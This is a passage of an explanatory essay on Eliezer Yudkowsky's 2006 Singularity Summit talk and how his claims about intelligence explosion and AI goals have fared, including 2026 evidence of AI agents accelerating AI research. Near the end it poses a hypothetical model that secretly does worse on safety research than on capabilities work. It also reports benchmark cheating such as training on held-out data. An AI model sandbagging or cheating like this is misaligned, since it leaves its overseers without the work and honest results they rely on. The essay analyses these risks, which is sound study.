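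Another attendee, who wrote a blog about macroeconomics, was more enthusiastic. He praised Kurzweil, Thrun, K. Eric Drexler and John Smart, but did not mention Yudkowsky. He was stunned by the "reactionary" attitude of many speakers and much of the audience, who feared that the future Kurzweil envisioned would end in disaster. A live blogger quoted by Fight Aging! also reported that the speakers with "the most reactionary views" got the most applause. Both writers favored the new technologies, so by "reactionary" they may have meant anything from wanting to ban them to warning about safety. Still, their reports suggest that the audience was more worried than one might expect at an event headlined by Kurzweil.

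The mailing lists contain little about the talk. In one thread two days before the summit, people discussed whether they could use laptops in the hall. Finney (2006) suggested in *no electronics at Singularity Summit???* that anyone sure of learning nothing new should not take up a seat.

A week after the summit, LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, complained that people in the field worked in isolation, shared no common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga proposed regular workshops and a technology roadmap. The lack of a common vocabulary was a problem for Yudkowsky too, but for him more action was not clearly an improvement, because a team that built a self-improving AI before it understood how to keep the AI's goals stable could do enormous harm.

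### The recordings and the three schools

The talk was circulating as a video by April 2007 and appeared in an index of all the summit talks by 2011, but neither seems to have started much discussion of it. At the second summit, in September 2007, Yudkowsky directly addressed the confusion over the word "singularity" in a talk that MIRI lists, with audio and a transcript, as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". For each school, he separated a basic claim from a stronger one.

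| School | Basic claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will create minds smarter than ours, and the future will become very strange | Nobody can predict what happens after that without being equally intelligent |
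| Intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | The feedback quickly leads to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' basic claims support one another but their stronger claims conflict. Kurzweil's dates for the 2040s assume that his curves continue after machines become smarter than people. Nobody could know that if the stronger event-horizon claim were true, and progress would jump far above the curves if the stronger intelligence-explosion claim were true. The *Chronicle* had combined the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools in one definition.

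The second summit drew a smaller crowd of about 600, according to Bailey's (2007) report for *Reason* magazine, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Bailey opened with the question of what a superintelligent AI would choose to do with humanity, which was much closer to Yudkowsky's concern than to Kurzweil's curves of technological progress. But many people still confused the two men's ideas. In *Scientific American*'s *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalled that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

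## How the talk's two main claims have held up

Yudkowsky differed from Kurzweil on two points that people have since debated and partly measured. He expected the decisive change to come from an AI improving its own design rather than from faster computers, and he thought the AI's goals would determine whether the change was good. He made both points explicitly in other writing, not in the passage quoted from the Stanford talk.

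### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky turned the first claim into the question of how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system starts at level 100, its first redesign adds 10 points, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never total more than 20, so the system never passes level 120. If the multiple is 1.2, the first ten rounds add about 260 points, and the eleventh adds another 62. The talk's conclusion, that AI could reshape the universe more than all human action so far, holds only if the gains grow, as in the second case, or if the first gain is so large that the later ones hardly matter.

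The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky's example was the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of the neutrons came out late, so the output doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi could watch it for 28 minutes before shutting it down. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same multiple on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky meant the reactor only as an analogy, but AI research also has delays, such as running experiments, training the next model and building chip factories.

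He also described the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI using its intelligence to improve itself under those conditions would soon gain almost nothing. His evidence against a fizzle was that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, and engineers may run into difficulties at different points.

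### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson also expected machines to transform the economy. In 1998 he predicted that it would eventually take between a month and a year to double in size. But he doubted that one AI, or one small team, could achieve this ahead of everyone else, and he debated the point with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

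Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

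He added that competitors stay more evenly matched when information leaks between them and they share standards. He believed this was why farming and industry had produced less one-sided outcomes than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form of life.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not tight enough. He proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, to Hanson's list of relevant factors. He argued that a better mouse helped Engelbart's engineers but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI's output could be a better AI. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

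Recursivity is a good reason to expect an AI to improve faster than Engelbart's team did. But the AI would still need thousands of small insights, so recursivity helps only if the AI can find most of them itself or copy them from others. In 2008 no machine could do enough research to test this.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, which helps in interpreting the later evidence. In a speed explosion, each generation of AI runs faster than the last and so designs its successor in less time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. In an intelligence explosion, each generation is more capable than the last. Either could happen without the other, since AIs might think at enormous speed without ever having better ideas than people, or might become steadily smarter while each step took longer. In a later paper that Yudkowsky quotes,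 Chalmers identified the key assumption behind an intelligence explosion as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. In the example above, this corresponds to a multiple of 1.

### Agents at work in AI laboratories

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how much the company speeds up its research by using agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose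 from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI's researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

These figures concern work that people had already defined. In interviews, OpenAI's staff still criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In at least the second case, an AI helped design a better AI, which is the step Good described.

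The Rundown AI reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, another leading AI company, led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this number, which makes it weaker evidence than a count of completed tasks.

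Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's figures to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Such forecasts often extrapolate from benchmarks of the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, one such extrapolation gave task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. His comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of ordinary research work. But it doesn't establish how large the feedback is, because agents can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks.

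### A test of research judgment

Writing code faster is closer to Chalmers's speed explosion, while choosing better experiments is closer to his intelligence explosion. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the choice of experiments separately from coding. They built eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

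The researchers recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent and computing budget, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

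This result most directly supports Yudkowsky's first claim, because better judgment had the same effect as a faster computer. A laboratory whose researchers are twice as efficient on this measure can reach the same result in half the time on the same hardware. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models were getting to good solutions much sooner, but their final scores were improving much more slowly. Measured by their best solution after the full 40 hours, their performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

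Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 submitted solutions for new ideas. Most either followed a known recipe or combined published methods, some altered a published method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human solutions contained none either. This fits Hanson's view that progress consists of many small insights from a large community, since the models drew on other people's published work. But a single model could find and combine those insights by itself, which Engelbart's tools could not do.

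The tasks were easier than real AI research in one important way, because each came with a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The test also didn't require choosing which problems are worth solving.

*TasteVal* also estimates whether the loop could sustain itself. It uses an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI keeps algorithmic progress going on its own only if each extra point on an index of AI capability raises research effort by at least about 17 percent. This threshold corresponds to a multiple of 1 in the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is only about 9 percent, but they left out improvements in research judgment. When Jaffe and Sherburn include those improvements,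 they calculate that progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

However, that result assumes a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favorable estimates, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. OpenAI's figures describe agents that still need people to assign their work, so that assumption does not yet hold there.

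### Separating better AI from more computing

Computing power has grown throughout this period. More chips let a company train larger models and run more experiments and more agents. When its models improve faster, any of these may be the cause, and even the agents' work depends on chips.

OpenAI's records show that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from agents.

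The most thorough attempt to separate the causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

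Outsiders can check only part of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since larger training runs also contribute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double progress overall. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labor *L* and experimental computing *C* matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to

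√(*L* × *C*).

If *C* stays on its old path, labor has to increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve, which is close, although people may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The same formula limits Yudkowsky's first claim. If the computing power available for experiments stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labor would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. An AI that chose better experiments would get around part of this limit, which is why the *TasteVal* result matters. Some researchers expect a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving rapidly without more chips. Nobody has observed one yet, because no leading laboratory's progress has kept accelerating after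 it stopped adding chips.

Today's feedback loop also differs from the one Yudkowsky described, in which an AI rewrites its own source code. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents help people design and train a later model, and people decide what that model should do.

### Goals as the central problem

Yudkowsky has continued to treat an AI's power and its goals as separate questions. In the 2008 debate, when Hanson used "friendliness" to discuss whether one competitor might dominate the rest, Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than all others and still be Friendly, if it didn't kill people or order them around. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he wrote that a very fast takeoff is not necessarily bad, and that the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

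The distinction matters for self-improvement. Suppose a company uses a model to help build its successor, and the model, without telling anyone, does worse work on safety research than on research to make AI more capable, though it is equally able at both. Tests of its abilities would not reveal the problem, and the company would get a more capable successor with less of the safety work it had counted on.

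An open refusal would do much less harm, because the company could give the work to people or to another model. The case illustrates Yudkowsky's view that a more capable AI will not automatically do what its builders want, but it is not evidence for it.

*TasteVal* offers a little direct evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether models had cheated by getting their scores in ways the tasks did not permit, and found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. Among the submissions they rejected, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results, which every task forbade. They thought cheating was rare partly because they had designed the prompts and tasks to discourage it, so the same models may behave differently elsewhere.

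Yudkowsky no longer believes that people solved the problem in time. In a TED talk in April 2023, he said he had tried to start work on AI goals early so there would be less of a rush later, and added, "I consider myself to have failed." A few weeks earlier, in *Time* magazine, he had called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. That proposal went further than the regulation Bill Hibbard had wanted in 2006, and it reversed Yudkowsky's 2001 view that government rules would be unworkable.

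His institute, MIRI, which was founded to build a Friendly AI, also changed direction. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI had concluded that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system, and it now sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It also formed a team to study how governments could carry out and verify a halt. Before the summit, Kip Werking had asked Tyler Emerson about this policy of delay.

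MIRI's change of strategy reflects its judgment of how hard the problem is and how much time remains. It is weak evidence about whether goals matter most, since Yudkowsky and MIRI already believed they do. Some people who accept that an intelligence explosion is likely challenged the second claim more directly.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, argued that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how hard this would be to handle, they imagined the discoveries of the past hundred years arriving within ten, while people and governments made decisions no faster than before. Besides AI with bad goals, the dangers they listed include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, and disputes over resources in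 space. They also raised the question of what people would owe to AI systems that might have experiences.

Giving an AI good goals would not solve all of these problems. An AI that obeys its owner could help that owner take over a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed that people could leave some of the problems to a well-behaved superintelligence. They thought it would come too late for others, because a group might seize power or countries might set lasting precedents first.

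How far this weakens Yudkowsky's second claim depends on whether one AI gets far ahead of the others, as he expected. The measurements from 2026 do not show whether that will happen, but information is still leaking between competitors, as Hanson described. For instance, *TasteVal*'s models did their best work by combining other researchers' published methods.
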